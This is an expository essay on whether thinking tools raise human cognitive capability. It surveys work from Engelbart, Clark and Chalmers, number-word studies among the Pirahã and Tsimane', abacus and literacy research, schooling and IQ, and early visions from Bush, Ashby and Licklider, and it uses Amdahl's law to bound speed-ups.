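# Can Tools That Amplify Intelligence Substantially Raise Their Users' Cognitive Capability?

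## What counts as raising cognitive capability

Intelligence amplification means raising what a person can accomplish mentally through outside aids and methods for using them, without altering the brain directly. These aids include writing, numerals, maps, slide rules, computers and language models. The user brings much the same core cognitive processes to each of them, such as working memory, pattern recognition and the generation of ideas, so the gain has to come from the aid or from what the user learns by working with it. People disagree about how large these gains have been, how much of them stays with the user, and whether better tools for thinking speed up the invention of still better ones. The last question has become more pressing now that companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help build the next AI systems.

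### Tools, replacements and implants

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect working at a large screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect shapes a building, moves it on its hillside and views it from the road. The computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about the window. A program that turned a client's wishes directly into finished drawings would get the client a building sooner, but it would not make an architect more capable.

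Every tool replaces its user in some step, and when that step is a mental one, psychologists call this cognitive offloading. A pocket calculator replaces a physicist at long division and amplifies her at physics, so whether a tool counts as amplifying or replacing its user depends on the task being measured. Telling the two apart also requires knowing how well the tool does alone. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Pairing tended to help where the human was the stronger partner. Comparing only assisted with unassisted people would have missed this and counted some replacement as amplification.

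The definition of intelligence amplification excludes drugs, surgery and implants because they act on the core processes themselves. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes a hypothetical neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as a computer does. The definition excludes this implant, but Clark and Chalmers use it to argue that the boundary of the skull matters less than most people suppose.

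### With the tool, and after it

A student may write better essays with a planning program without becoming a better writer. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which appear later, when the person works without it. The paper also calls these later effects the "cognitive residue". The first is the gain in use, the improvement in performance while the person has the tool. The second is the retained gain, the improvement that remains when the person no longer has the tool, and it can be negative.

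Salomon and his co-authors argued that both gains depend on the user's mindful engagement. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) rejects the common belief, which it calls the "fingertip effect," that people will exploit a support system more or less as soon as they have it. Perkins's main evidence came from studies of students using word processors. The students could have reorganized whole texts, but they mostly corrected spelling, grammar and style and enjoyed the clean printouts. Experienced writers did use word processors to restructure their texts, but they had already been doing so by hand.

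Some tools greatly improve what their users can do without them. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) lists written language, maps, graphs and Arabic numerals as aids that people can internalize, and adds that not every technology leaves its users more capable when they don't have it.

The retained gain is hard to measure because it depends on the comparison. In an invented example, a student scores 50 on an essay test, then uses the planning program for a term. At the end she scores 85 with it and 60 without it, so she has retained 10 points compared with her own starting score. But a classmate who also began at 50, and who practised for the same term without any program, now scores 70. Compared with ordinary practice, the first student's retained gain is minus 10. Both figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of the program could each quote the one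 that supports their view.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, builds this point into a protocol for studying people who check factual claims with AI. He defines two quantities. The first, the Epistemic Transfer Effect, is the average difference in later unassisted performance between people who practised in one way, *c*, and people who practised in another, *k*:

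ETE(*c*, *k*) = E[Y(*c*) − Y(*k*)]

Here Y is a person's later accuracy on claims that are new to them, and E is the average over people and claims. The second, the Tool-Removal Cost, compares performance with and without the tool at one moment, for people with the same history. In the invented example it is 85 minus 60, or 25 points. Trattner warns that, despite its name, this number does not measure lost skill. The student may never have been able to score above 60 without the tool.

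Trattner also wants the later test delayed, so that researchers do not mistake a short-lived effect for a lasting one. Riva and colleagues point out that when an experimenter withdraws an aid and tests people immediately, a drop in performance may partly reflect lower motivation or the need to adjust to changed conditions. A World Economic Forum article (2021) raised a similar objection to claims that digital technology harms memory and attention. It argued that the effects researchers had shown were temporary, and that technology had reduced the need for certain mental functions without reducing the ability to perform them. That was a fair reading of thin evidence, but experiments that withdraw a generative AI assistant have since found losses in some settings and lasting gains in others.

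### Is removing the tool a fair test?

To call a gain retained, one must be able to say where the person stops and the tool begins. Clark and Chalmers deny that the skin is the obvious boundary. They compare three people who must judge whether a shape on a screen fits a socket. One rotates the shape in her head, one can press a button that rotates it on the screen, and one has a neural implant that does the rotation. They argue that the implant looks as cognitive as ordinary mental rotation, and that the button carries out the same kind of computation as the implant. The button and the implant differ in which side of the skull the computation happens on, but relying on that difference assumes the point in dispute. They conclude that if a process would count as cognitive in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

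The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio observed that players of the computer game Tetris often turned a piece to find out whether it would fit, before they had decided where to put it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help the actor think. They calculated that turning a piece 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000.

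Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processing to belief. Inga hears of an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook that he always carries, and goes there too. If Inga believed the address before she recalled it, they argue, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, since the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

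- the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without it where it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he accepts the information automatically when he finds it;
- he consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They regard the fourth as open to argument. The philosopher Brie Gertler, discussing the paper, separates its claim about processing from its claim about belief and finds the claim about belief more contentious. Intelligence amplification requires only the claim about processing.

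The objection Clark and Chalmers take most seriously is that real cognition may have to be portable, a "Naked Mind" that a person can bring to any task in any surroundings. They grant that this package of basic resources "is of interest in its own right". But they reply that portability matters only because it makes the resources reliable, and an outside aid can be reliable too, like the slide rule an engineer once carried everywhere on his belt. Brains also fail at times, through sleep, drink or injury, and we still count memory as part of the mind.

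Dror and Harnad object more bluntly in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*. They hold that cognizing is a mental state and that a notebook or a computer, having no mental states, can contribute to a person's thinking but can't think. Yet they also hold that people who offload work onto technology extend their performance beyond the limits of their own brain power. Both sides therefore agree that a person can do more with the tool, which is the point that matters for measurement.

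Clark and Chalmers say that removing the outside component lowers the competence of the whole, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". On that view, confiscating Otto's notebook and then testing his memory for addresses shows how badly the loss has damaged him, not that the notebook failed to help. Testing people without a tool is a good measure of what they have learned, which matters whenever the tool may be missing or wrong, but it is a poor measure of whether the tool has raised their capability for work in which they will have it.

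The second of these, a wrong aid, matters more for some tools than for others. Otto's notebook holds what Otto himself once accepted. An AI assistant produces statements that its user has never seen, and a careful user will not accept them automatically, so the assistant lacks two of the four features even if it is always within reach. To judge its output, the user needs some ability independent of it. This is why Riva and colleagues distinguish individual ability from the capability of the human-AI system, which can improve while the human skills needed to supervise it weaken.

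### Four meanings of "substantial"

Engelbart defined increased capability as a mixture of understanding situations faster, understanding them better, and gaining a useful understanding of situations that were previously too complex, along with the corresponding gains in solving problems. His research strategy adds a fourth kind of gain.

A tool may let people do the same work faster, as the Tetris button does, and measuring this gain takes only a clock. It may also let them do better work in the same time. Perkins describes an engineer who designs a bridge with computer-aided design software and can view the evolving structure precisely from any angle, which would require tedious redrawing with pencil and paper. Gains in quality are harder to measure and easier to exaggerate, because someone has to judge whether the bridge is better. Finally, a tool may let its user solve a problem they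 could not have solved at all without it. Perkins cites developmental studies suggesting that limits on short-term memory put some concepts beyond a learner, and that well-designed surroundings can substitute for the missing memory.

The remaining kind of gain is building better tools faster. A programmer who writes a good compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run) can use it to write the next compiler sooner. Engelbart recommended pursuing the quickest gains first, then using the increased effectiveness to achieve the next ones.

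A tool can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. The students with word processors produced tidier pages, but Perkins's account gives little sign that they produced better arguments. A claim of "substantial" improvement must therefore specify a unit of measurement before anyone can agree or disagree with it.

### The limit on speed

For speed alone, a short calculation sets a firm limit. Let a job take one unit of time. A tool speeds up a fraction *f* of it by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − *f*, and the part that the tool touches now takes *f*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

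speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*), where 1 − *f* is the untouched share, the fraction of the work that the tool does not speed up. Computer scientists call the speed-up formula Amdahl's law, and Hill and Marty's *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* applies it to chips with many processing cores. If 99 per cent of a program can run in parallel, 16 basic cores make it about 14 times faster, 256 make it 72 times faster, and 1,024 make it only 91 times faster, while no number of cores can make it more than 100 times faster.

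Suppose a writer needs ten hours for an essay and spends one of them typing. A tool that makes typing five times faster cuts that hour to 12 minutes, so the essay takes 9 hours 12 minutes, an overall speed-up of about 1.09. If the tool also helps with finding sources and drafting, so that half the work goes five times faster, five hours become one. The essay then takes six hours, a speed-up of about 1.67. The table adds two larger fractions of the work and a tool ten times as powerful.

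| Fraction of the work the tool speeds up (*f*) | Speed-up if *s* = 5 | Speed-up if *s* = 50 | Ceiling, 1/(1 − *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 8.47 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.81 | 33.6 | 100 |

In the top row, making the tool ten times as powerful gains the writer almost nothing, while extending it to more of the work gains a great deal. As tools improve, the work they don't help with also takes up a larger share of the time. In the six-hour essay, that work takes five hours, or 83 per cent of the total, up from 50 per cent. For many kinds of mental work, those are the hours in which the person decides what to say.

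The calculation assumes that the tool creates no new work, so it can overstate the gain. If the writer who saved 48 minutes by typing faster spends 48 minutes correcting what the tool produced, she saves no time overall. The formula also ignores quality. A writer who spends her four saved hours on another round of revision shows a speed-up of exactly 1, although her essay may be much better. The formula also can't be applied to a problem that a person could never have solved unaided, because there is no original time to compare with. The ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*) therefore applies only to doing existing work faster.

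### One large gain, or many that compound

Suppose one invention makes a profession ten times as productive but leads to no further gains. Another makes its users only 20 per cent more productive, but they use each year's gain to produce another 20 per cent the next year. The second group reaches 8.9 times its starting productivity after 12 years, passes the first group at 10.7 times in the thirteenth, and continues to improve. The size of a tool's initial gain therefore doesn't show whether gains will compound. That depends on whether the work being improved is making better tools, and whether each round leaves enough for the next one to improve.

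The share of work that tools don't speed up also limits toolmaking. Suppose a team needs 12 months to build each new tool, and its latest tool makes half of that work five times faster. The next tool then takes 7.2 months. More powerful tools that speed up only the same half can bring the interval closer to six months, but never below it. Going below six months requires tools that speed up some of the other half. Otherwise, once the interval nears six months, progress can keep accelerating only if each new tool is a bigger advance than the last. Whether that happens depends on the feedback factor *k*, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. Successive improvements shrink towards zero if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

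## Writing, number words and the abacus

The strongest historical case for large gains from thinking tools rests on number words, numerals and scripts. Their benefits have had far longer to compound than those of any computer, and astronomy or a city's accounts are hard to imagine without some way to record quantities. But the effects of each tool are hard to separate historically, because writing, schools, trade and government tended to arrive together. A few researchers have studied people who had one of these tools without the others, or who lacked one that almost everyone else has.

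### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers of the Brazilian Amazon, have three words that researchers once translated as roughly "one", "two" and "many". In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) checked the translation by setting out spools of thread and asking speakers how many there were. Speakers used *hói* for a single spool when the researchers started with one and added more, but for as many as six when the researchers started with ten and took spools away. The word seems to mean something like "few", and the language appears to have no word for exactly one.

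The researchers then asked 14 adults, most of the adults in one village, to lay out a line of balloons equal in number to a set of spools. The tasks differed in how they saw the spools. Only nine did the last task.

| Position of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced row alongside the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| Row alongside the balloons, in irregular clusters | 50 of 56 |
| Row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
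| Row behind a folder, after the participant had seen it | 24 of 56 |
| Inside an opaque cup, after falling in one at a time | 12 of 36 |

In the harder tasks, the spread of the answers grew in proportion to the number of spools and was 15 to 21 per cent of that number. This pattern is typical of estimating a quantity rather than counting it. With eight spools, errors of about one were normal.

With the even row, a participant could put one balloon next to each spool without knowing the total. Doing this correctly still required understanding that one extra balloon would spoil the match. Frank and colleagues therefore conclude that number words put exact quantities into a form people can remember and carry across a gap in time or space, but don't create the idea of exact quantity. English speakers also fell back on estimation when a competing verbal task kept them from counting in words.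 Even after a lifetime of counting, their underlying sense of quantity seems to work much as it does in people who have never counted.

The result for the even row is disputed. Gordon ran the first of these studies in 2004 and found errors there as well. Frank and colleagues suspect that his materials, AA batteries on an uneven surface, rolled about during the trials. The MIT laboratory behind the 2008 study also questions, in *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, whether Gordon's participants understood the task, since he had no good translator. But a later retest again found errors above three in the simplest task. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three Pirahã studies, treats number language as augmenting people's ability to recognize exact quantities above three.

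In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) compared people within one culture instead of across distant ones. They tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, some of whom knew many more number words than others. In a simple matching task, each person switched from exact answers to approximate ones somewhere within the range of numbers they could count. Pitt and colleagues infer that language makes large exact number concepts possible, a stronger claim than the one Frank and colleagues make. Adults who can count further may also differ in schooling or in how often they handle money, so I would not treat the stronger claim as settled. The weaker claim, that number words let people do reliably what they otherwise do badly, is enough here. In the cup task, no amount of extra time would make up for the missing words.

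### Multiplying on paper

It is hard to multiply 27 by 14 using only number words, because there are soon too many intermediate results to remember. Written numerals put some of this information on the page, and how much depends on the notation. *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1995) analyses numerals by their dimensions, how a notation represents each dimension, their bases and their symbols. It focuses mainly on how external representations, the marks on the page, interact with internal ones, which the reader has to supply.

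An Arabic digit has two dimensions. Its shape gives a value from 0 to 9, which the reader must have memorized. Its position gives a power of ten, which the reader can see. Long multiplication exploits the visible part:

1. Multiply 4 by 7 to get 28. Write 8 in the ones column and carry 2.
2. Multiply 4 by 2 to get 8, and add the 2 to get 10. The first row is now 108.
3. The 1 in 14 stands for ten, so write 27 one column further left. The second row is 270.
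4. Add the columns to get 378.

In step 2 the person is multiplying 4 by 20, but the digit's column accounts for the factor of ten, so they only need to remember that 4 × 2 = 8. The same fact also works for 40 × 20 and 4 × 2,000. Someone who knows the products up to 9 × 9 can therefore multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper.

Roman numerals arrange things differently. An X means ten wherever it stands, so the reader has to remember the power of ten from the letter's shape. But the reader can see how many tens there are by counting the Xs. To multiply XXVII by XIV, it helps to write the 14 as XIIII:

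1. Multiply XXVII by X, letter by letter. X times X is C, V times X is L, and I times X is X, which gives CCLXX.
2. Multiply XXVII by IIII by copying it four times. This gives eight Xs, four Vs and eight Is.
3. Tidy up. Five Is make a V, which leaves III and five Vs. Four Vs make two Xs, which leaves one V and ten Xs, and the ten Xs make C. The result is CVIII.
4. Gather the letters of CCLXX and CVIII to get CCCLXXVIII, or 378.

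The method works, and its final addition is easier than with Arabic numerals because there are no sums to remember, but it takes more steps. Done strictly letter by letter, this multiplication needs 25 small products, compared with four in Arabic numerals. For 888 × 888, the Roman method needs 144 products and the Arabic method nine, because 888 in Roman numerals, DCCCLXXXVIII, has twelve letters.

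On the other hand, users of Roman numerals have less to memorize. The six letters from V to M give 21 products to learn, while the digits from 2 to 9 give 36, leaving out multiplication by one in both cases. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (2008) compares step-by-step models of both systems and concludes that Roman numerals are "computationally similar" to Arabic ones, with trade-offs between the notation, the procedure and the resources a person uses. That claim is disputed, but the advantage of Arabic numerals still seems limited to certain tasks, most clearly long multiplication on paper. People who wrote in Roman numerals could also calculate on a counting board and write down only the answer.

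### An abacus in the head

The abacus allows a more direct test of whether a tool changes its user, because people can learn to work without the physical object. An abacus has one column of beads for each place value. Students of mental abacus first learn to calculate by moving real beads, then by moving the beads of an imagined abacus. Experts rival electronic calculators in speed and accuracy. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, a study of children in India, suggests that mental abacus users hold the image in visual working memory as a series of separate columns. Interfering with their use of language barely disrupts their calculations.

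Experts may be unusual people to begin with, so Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016, *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*) ran a randomized trial at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. They assigned 204 children aged five to seven to either abacus lessons or extra lessons from the standard mathematics curriculum, for three hours a week over three years, on top of ordinary mathematics classes. The control group therefore had as much extra practice as the abacus group, which a fair test of retained gains requires.

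By the end, the abacus group scored 0.60 standard deviations higher than the control group on an arithmetic test (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.89). If scores are normally distributed, the average abacus student did better than about 73 per cent of the control group. The differences were smaller on standardized tests of calculation (0.24) and mathematical fluency (0.13), and on a test of place value (0.28).

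Barner and colleagues also found that three years of manipulating imaginary beads largely failed to improve the abilities that the technique relies on. At the end of the trial, the groups differed by 0.05 standard deviations in spatial working memory, −0.06 in mental rotation and −0.14 on Raven's matrices, a widely used test of abstract reasoning. All three differences are well within the range of chance. Verbal working memory showed a lead of 0.26, but its uncertainty interval included zero. Most of that lead came from a spurt in the first year, when the children were still working mainly with real beads.

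Spatial working memory predicted which children would benefit from the abacus lessons. Children who started in the upper half on this measure made large gains in arithmetic, while those in the lower half did about as well as they would have done with ordinary lessons. The technique used spatial working memory but left it roughly unchanged.

The size of the arithmetic gain is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Despite random assignment, the abacus group began ahead on two of the four mathematics tests. Barner and colleagues corrected for this by modelling each child's growth, but they advise caution until someone repeats the trial. One experienced teacher taught all the abacus lessons, so part of the effect could be due to that teacher. The trial also did not compare the abacus with equally intensive drilling in arithmetic.

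### Literacy without school

People have made much larger claims for writing. Plato has Socrates warn that letters will produce forgetfulness and "the show of wisdom without the reality". By the 1960s many scholars believed nearly the reverse, that literacy makes abstract thought possible. Readers of the anthropologist Jack Goody often credit him with this view, although he also wrote that literacy's effects depend on the surrounding culture. In one version of his argument, learning to write teaches people to analyse language itself. Engelbart's 1962 proposals drew on a related hypothesis, that how people handle symbols shapes how they think. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had looked for changes in reasoning among Uzbek villagers as literacy and schooling reached them together.

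Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, point out that the research behind these claims compared people who had been to school with people who had not, so it never tested literacy on its own. They looked for a place where people learned to read and write without going to school. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, notes that they had Luria's expedition in mind when they planned the work. The Vai of Liberia had invented their own syllabic script about 150 years earlier. They passed it on without schools or professional teachers, and between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write it. According to the publisher's summary of Scribner and Cole's later book, *The psychology of literacy* (1981), about half of those literate in Vai had no formal schooling.

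Scribner and Cole gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including the sorting and verbal reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had used to make their case for literacy. People with more years of school did better, but people who could read and write Vai and had not been to school did no better than people who could not read at all. A second round tested whether literacy helps people analyze language, with questions about grammar, definitions and syllogisms. Literacy brought small advantages on some tasks, such as explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but no general improvement.

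So Scribner and Cole looked at how the Vai used their script. The Vai kept business ledgers, recorded gifts at funerals and, above all, wrote letters, between one and forty a month. A good letter has to make its subject clear to an absent reader, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave much fuller explanations than men who could not, both in speech and in dictated letters. They usually began with a general description of the game, just as Vai letter writers begin by stating their purpose.

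Reading Vai requires a different skill, because the script does not mark tone or leave spaces between words. Readers say strings of syllables aloud until they recognize the words. When Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into syllables, advanced readers understood them best, but they had no advantage when the recordings paused between whole words.

People retained these gains, since they showed them without a pen in hand, but the gains stayed close to what they had practised. That narrowness is strong evidence against the idea that learning a script reorganizes a person's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about a society with libraries, because the Vai used their script for a limited range of purposes and had no body of written literature. Scribner and Cole expected broader skills where people put writing to more varied and complex uses. Vai men were not randomly assigned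 to learn the script, but this would probably exaggerate the benefits of literacy rather than hide them.

### What a year of school adds

Among the Vai, the measurable improvement on general tests was associated with schooling, which combines writing, numerals and many other tools with years of guided practice. People who stay in school longer tend to have scored higher on intelligence tests already, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies designed to avoid this bias, with more than 600,000 participants. IQ scales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

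| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of education | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, allowing for earlier test scores | 1.2 | 63 |
| People before and after a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children on either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The overall average was 3.4 points, but it combines different kinds of study. The cut-off studies cover only children still in school, and 38 of their 86 estimates come from tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. Studies of changes in compulsory schooling laws probably give the cleanest evidence of cause and effect, at least for pupils who would otherwise have left early. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and one estimate of the benefit for young men was 3.7 points per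 extra year of schooling.

Some of the gain lasts for decades. In the studies of legal changes, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no significant decline in the effect up to age 71. In the studies that controlled for earlier scores, the estimated effect fell from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83. They knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up, so multiplying any of these figures by 12 years of school would be a guess.

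A higher IQ score can come from better performance on a few parts of the test, or from an increase in *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to separate the two. They studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and who took ten varied tests at about 70. They compared three models, in which education raises only *g*, both *g* and some particular skills, or only particular skills. The skills-only model fitted best. In that model, education had its strongest direct link with memory for stories, and no significant direct link with three tests, all of which measure how much a person can hold in mind at once.

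When they adjusted each later test separately for the score at 11, the result weakened somewhat, and the skills-only model was only marginally better than the mixed one. The review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* raises a deeper objection, that the finding depends on what *g* is. If *g* is a single underlying trait, the evidence suggests that education does not directly raise it. But *g* may be only a summary of narrower abilities that help one another grow, as when reasoning helps someone learn vocabulary. Education could then act only on those abilities, so we would expect no direct effect on *g*. Better statistics on the same test scores may not decide between these views.

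### Large gains that took centuries

The old tools probably helped by giving the mind's limited capacity better material to work with. A person who remembers the word "eight", for example, has one thing to hold in mind instead of eight spools. The tools are unlikely to have enlarged that basic capacity, because two studies found evidence that they do not change working memory. One studied children in India after three years of abacus lessons, and the other studied 70-year-old Scots with varying amounts of education. Neither study is decisive.

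This also explains why number words and the mental abacus persist so well. People carry them in their heads, so there is almost no difference between the gain in use and the retained gain. But someone who can multiply six-digit numbers with pencil and paper may be nearly helpless without them. None of the studies measured that gain in use. They tested what individuals could do on their own, usually in a single sitting.

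They also could not measure the effect of records accumulating over generations. Scribner and Cole warn against inferring changes in individual minds from the historical effects of writing. Writing could change individual minds only slightly and still have enormous effects on a civilization, because a reader can start from what a stranger worked out 300 years ago. I think most of the historical gain probably came this way, but no experiment has isolated it.

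Whatever the total gain from these tools, it came slowly. The abacus dates from 1200 or earlier. Hindu-Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones in Europe between about 1200 and 1500, for reasons that remain largely obscure, according to *Learning and understanding numeral systems*. After a century and a half, at most a quarter of Vai men could use the Vai script, even though literacy brought high status in their society. Even as a modern state, Norway took from 1955 to 1972 to extend two extra years of compulsory school to the whole country.

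Part of the delay comes from learning, because a better numeral system doesn't help people until they have learned it, and their children have to learn it again. The children in Vadodara needed more than 100 hours of lessons to gain their advantage in arithmetic. If better tools for thought did speed up the invention of further tools, in each round a tool had to spread through classrooms, workshops and markets, which could take longer than a lifetime.

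## Plans to amplify intelligence, 1945 to 1962

Numerals and the abacus spread over centuries without anyone directing their improvement. Between 1945 and 1962, a few scientists and engineers proposed to develop thinking tools deliberately, using the new electronics. They had little evidence, much of it from observing their own work, and they differed on where gains in capability would come from.

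### The memex

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush complained that methods of filing and finding research had not kept pace with science. Libraries might hold millions of fine thoughts, he wrote, but a scholar who could find only one a week was unlikely to keep up. He proposed the memex, an imaginary desk that stored its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm. Engelbart later quoted his description at length. The owner could join any two items by tapping a key, and could replay a series of joined items, called a trail, years later or copy it for a friend. In Bush's example, someone asking why the short Turkish bow had done better than the English longbow in the Crusades built a trail from an encyclopedia article through a history book to textbooks on elasticity.

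The memex does no reasoning, so its whole benefit comes from helping users find and connect information. Engelbart observed that a user could have done the same work with fairly ordinary photographic equipment and filing systems, but so slowly that memory and patience would have failed. Some methods are possible in principle but usable only when each step is fast enough. This makes it hard to assess a tool like the memex by timing it against the slower method, because nobody uses the slower method.

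### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) used the steam engine as an analogy. A person who works the controls and feeds the fire uses a little power to direct the much larger amount that the fuel releases. Ashby wanted a machine that would amplify intelligence in the same way, by doing part of the thinking.

He took intelligence to be the power of "appropriate selection", which means picking a right answer from the possible ones more often than chance would. Possible answers are plentiful, and TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* quotes his remark that any random sequence, "if long enough, will contain all the answers". According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an amplifier on his plan typically has one part that generates alternatives and a separate part that selects among them.

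An invented example shows how such a machine could select more than its designer did. A woman has lost the six-digit combination to her safe, so she builds a machine that tries a new combination every second and stops when the door opens. She has specified only what counts as success, but the machine picks one number out of a million, after about 500,000 tries on average, or just under six days. With a twelve-digit combination, it would need nearly 16,000 years on average. Generating possible answers is easy, and almost all the difficulty is in selecting among them efficiently.

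Chess is a less artificial case. Ashby had published a paper on it in 1952, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* If a programmer writes down all the good moves, the computer can play no better than the programmer. But a program might compute more alternatives, keep a better record of past successes and failures, and decide faster than its author could. Principia Cybernetica Web gives this as an example of a machine that comes to choose better than the person who built it.

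In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby holds that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The safe-opening machine gets its information from the door, since every failed attempt rules out one combination. A machine that could not test its guesses would do no better than chance, however fast it ran.

Ashby gave the field its name, but his amplifier does not help a person think. The woman gets her safe open without taking part in the search, and she is no better at finding combinations afterwards. The machine does the selecting, and she only chooses the goal. His design is closer to what people now call artificial intelligence than to a slide rule. Its user's abilities also do not inherently limit what it can do, whereas they may well limit a tool that works through the user's own thinking.

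### Licklider times himself

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a closer partnership between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours finding information, plotting graphs and converting other researchers' results into comparable form, after which he could often see the answer almost at once. A computer that took over this preparation would leave him more time to think.

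If a computer made the 85 per cent five times faster, Licklider would get through his work about three times as fast. Even with a much faster computer, he could work at most 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15 per cent would still take as long as before.

The ceiling depends heavily on the share of time spent on preparation, which Licklider measured only on himself. If the true share were 70 per cent, the ceiling would be 3.3, and if it were 95 per cent, it would be 20. Licklider admitted that his sample was inadequate. He also decided what counted as preparation, which is hard to separate from thinking because people get ideas while they plot graphs. A lawyer or a novelist might divide their time quite differently.

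Licklider also noticed that he chose problems partly by whether the clerical work was feasible. His log could not measure this effect, because he spent no time on the problems he avoided. The 85 per cent figure may therefore be a poor guide to the total gain, even for him.

### Engelbart's framework

Engelbart completed his 1962 report at the Stanford Research Institute under a contract with the US Air Force. He defined augmenting human intellect as making people better at understanding and solving complex problems, such as those of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, whether they lasted twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted to change people's whole way of working and excluded "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations."

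People already solve such problems with a great deal of help, and he sorted the help into four "augmentation means":

- **artifacts**, the physical objects people use for comfort and for handling materials or symbols;
- **language**, the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols attached to them;
- **methodology**, the procedures and strategies with which a person organizes work on a problem;
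- **training**, which brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

Someone from a society without cars has the same basic abilities as a city driver, but can't drive through traffic. Giving them a car would not be enough, because they would also need training. Engelbart therefore treated the trained person and their tools, concepts and methods as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He attributed capability to the whole system, a view close to the one Clark and Chalmers defended in 1998.

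During the study, people joked that Douglas Engelbart was looking for Ashby's "intelligence amplifier". He first rejected the term, then accepted it with the qualification that nobody's native intelligence would rise. He reasoned from how computers work. A computer running a complex program can seem intelligent, but underneath are program statements, then simple machine commands, then circuits, then transistors, each level more primitive than the one above. He concluded that the intelligence most likely comes from how the parts are organized. If brains get their intelligence in the same way, organizing a person's abilities into still higher levels, with the help of tools, should produce more of it. This is an argument by analogy, and it can't be used to estimate how large the increase would be.

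He pictured this organization as a hierarchy of processes. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, developing the subject, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it. Each of these consists of smaller processes, down to individual pencil strokes, and writing the memo may itself be one step in changing a policy. Some processes take place entirely within the person, some entirely within the artifact, and the rest involve both.

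Someone also has to decide which step comes next and check that it worked. Engelbart compared this "executive" work to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hires subcontractors and supervises them. In mental work, one person has to do the work of all the contractors and the labourers, with limited attention to divide among them. So a computer that only helped with planning and keeping track would still free some attention for the problem itself.

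### The writing machine

To show how one new tool could affect a whole hierarchy, Engelbart asked the reader to imagine a high-speed typewriter that prints specially coded characters. The writer sweeps a pen-like sensor along a printed line and the machine types a copy of it. This is recognizably the copying and pasting of a modern word processor. He traced its effects step by step:

1. The writer can quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones, typing only what is new.
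2. Because reordering is cheap, the first draft can be an outpouring of thoughts in any order, and reading it over prompts further ideas.
3. The writer can follow more complicated lines of thought, since a tangled draft no longer means hours of retyping.
4. Notes are easier to keep up to date, so it becomes worth keeping special files that feed into current work, which in turn make more complex procedures possible.

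Changes can also travel downwards, when a new high-level method makes a previously unused simple ability useful. The process can loop, because better handling of symbols helps people form better concepts, which they can use to organize more powerful ways of handling symbols. Engelbart thought most people considering computers as aids saw only a "one-pass improvement" and missed this loop.

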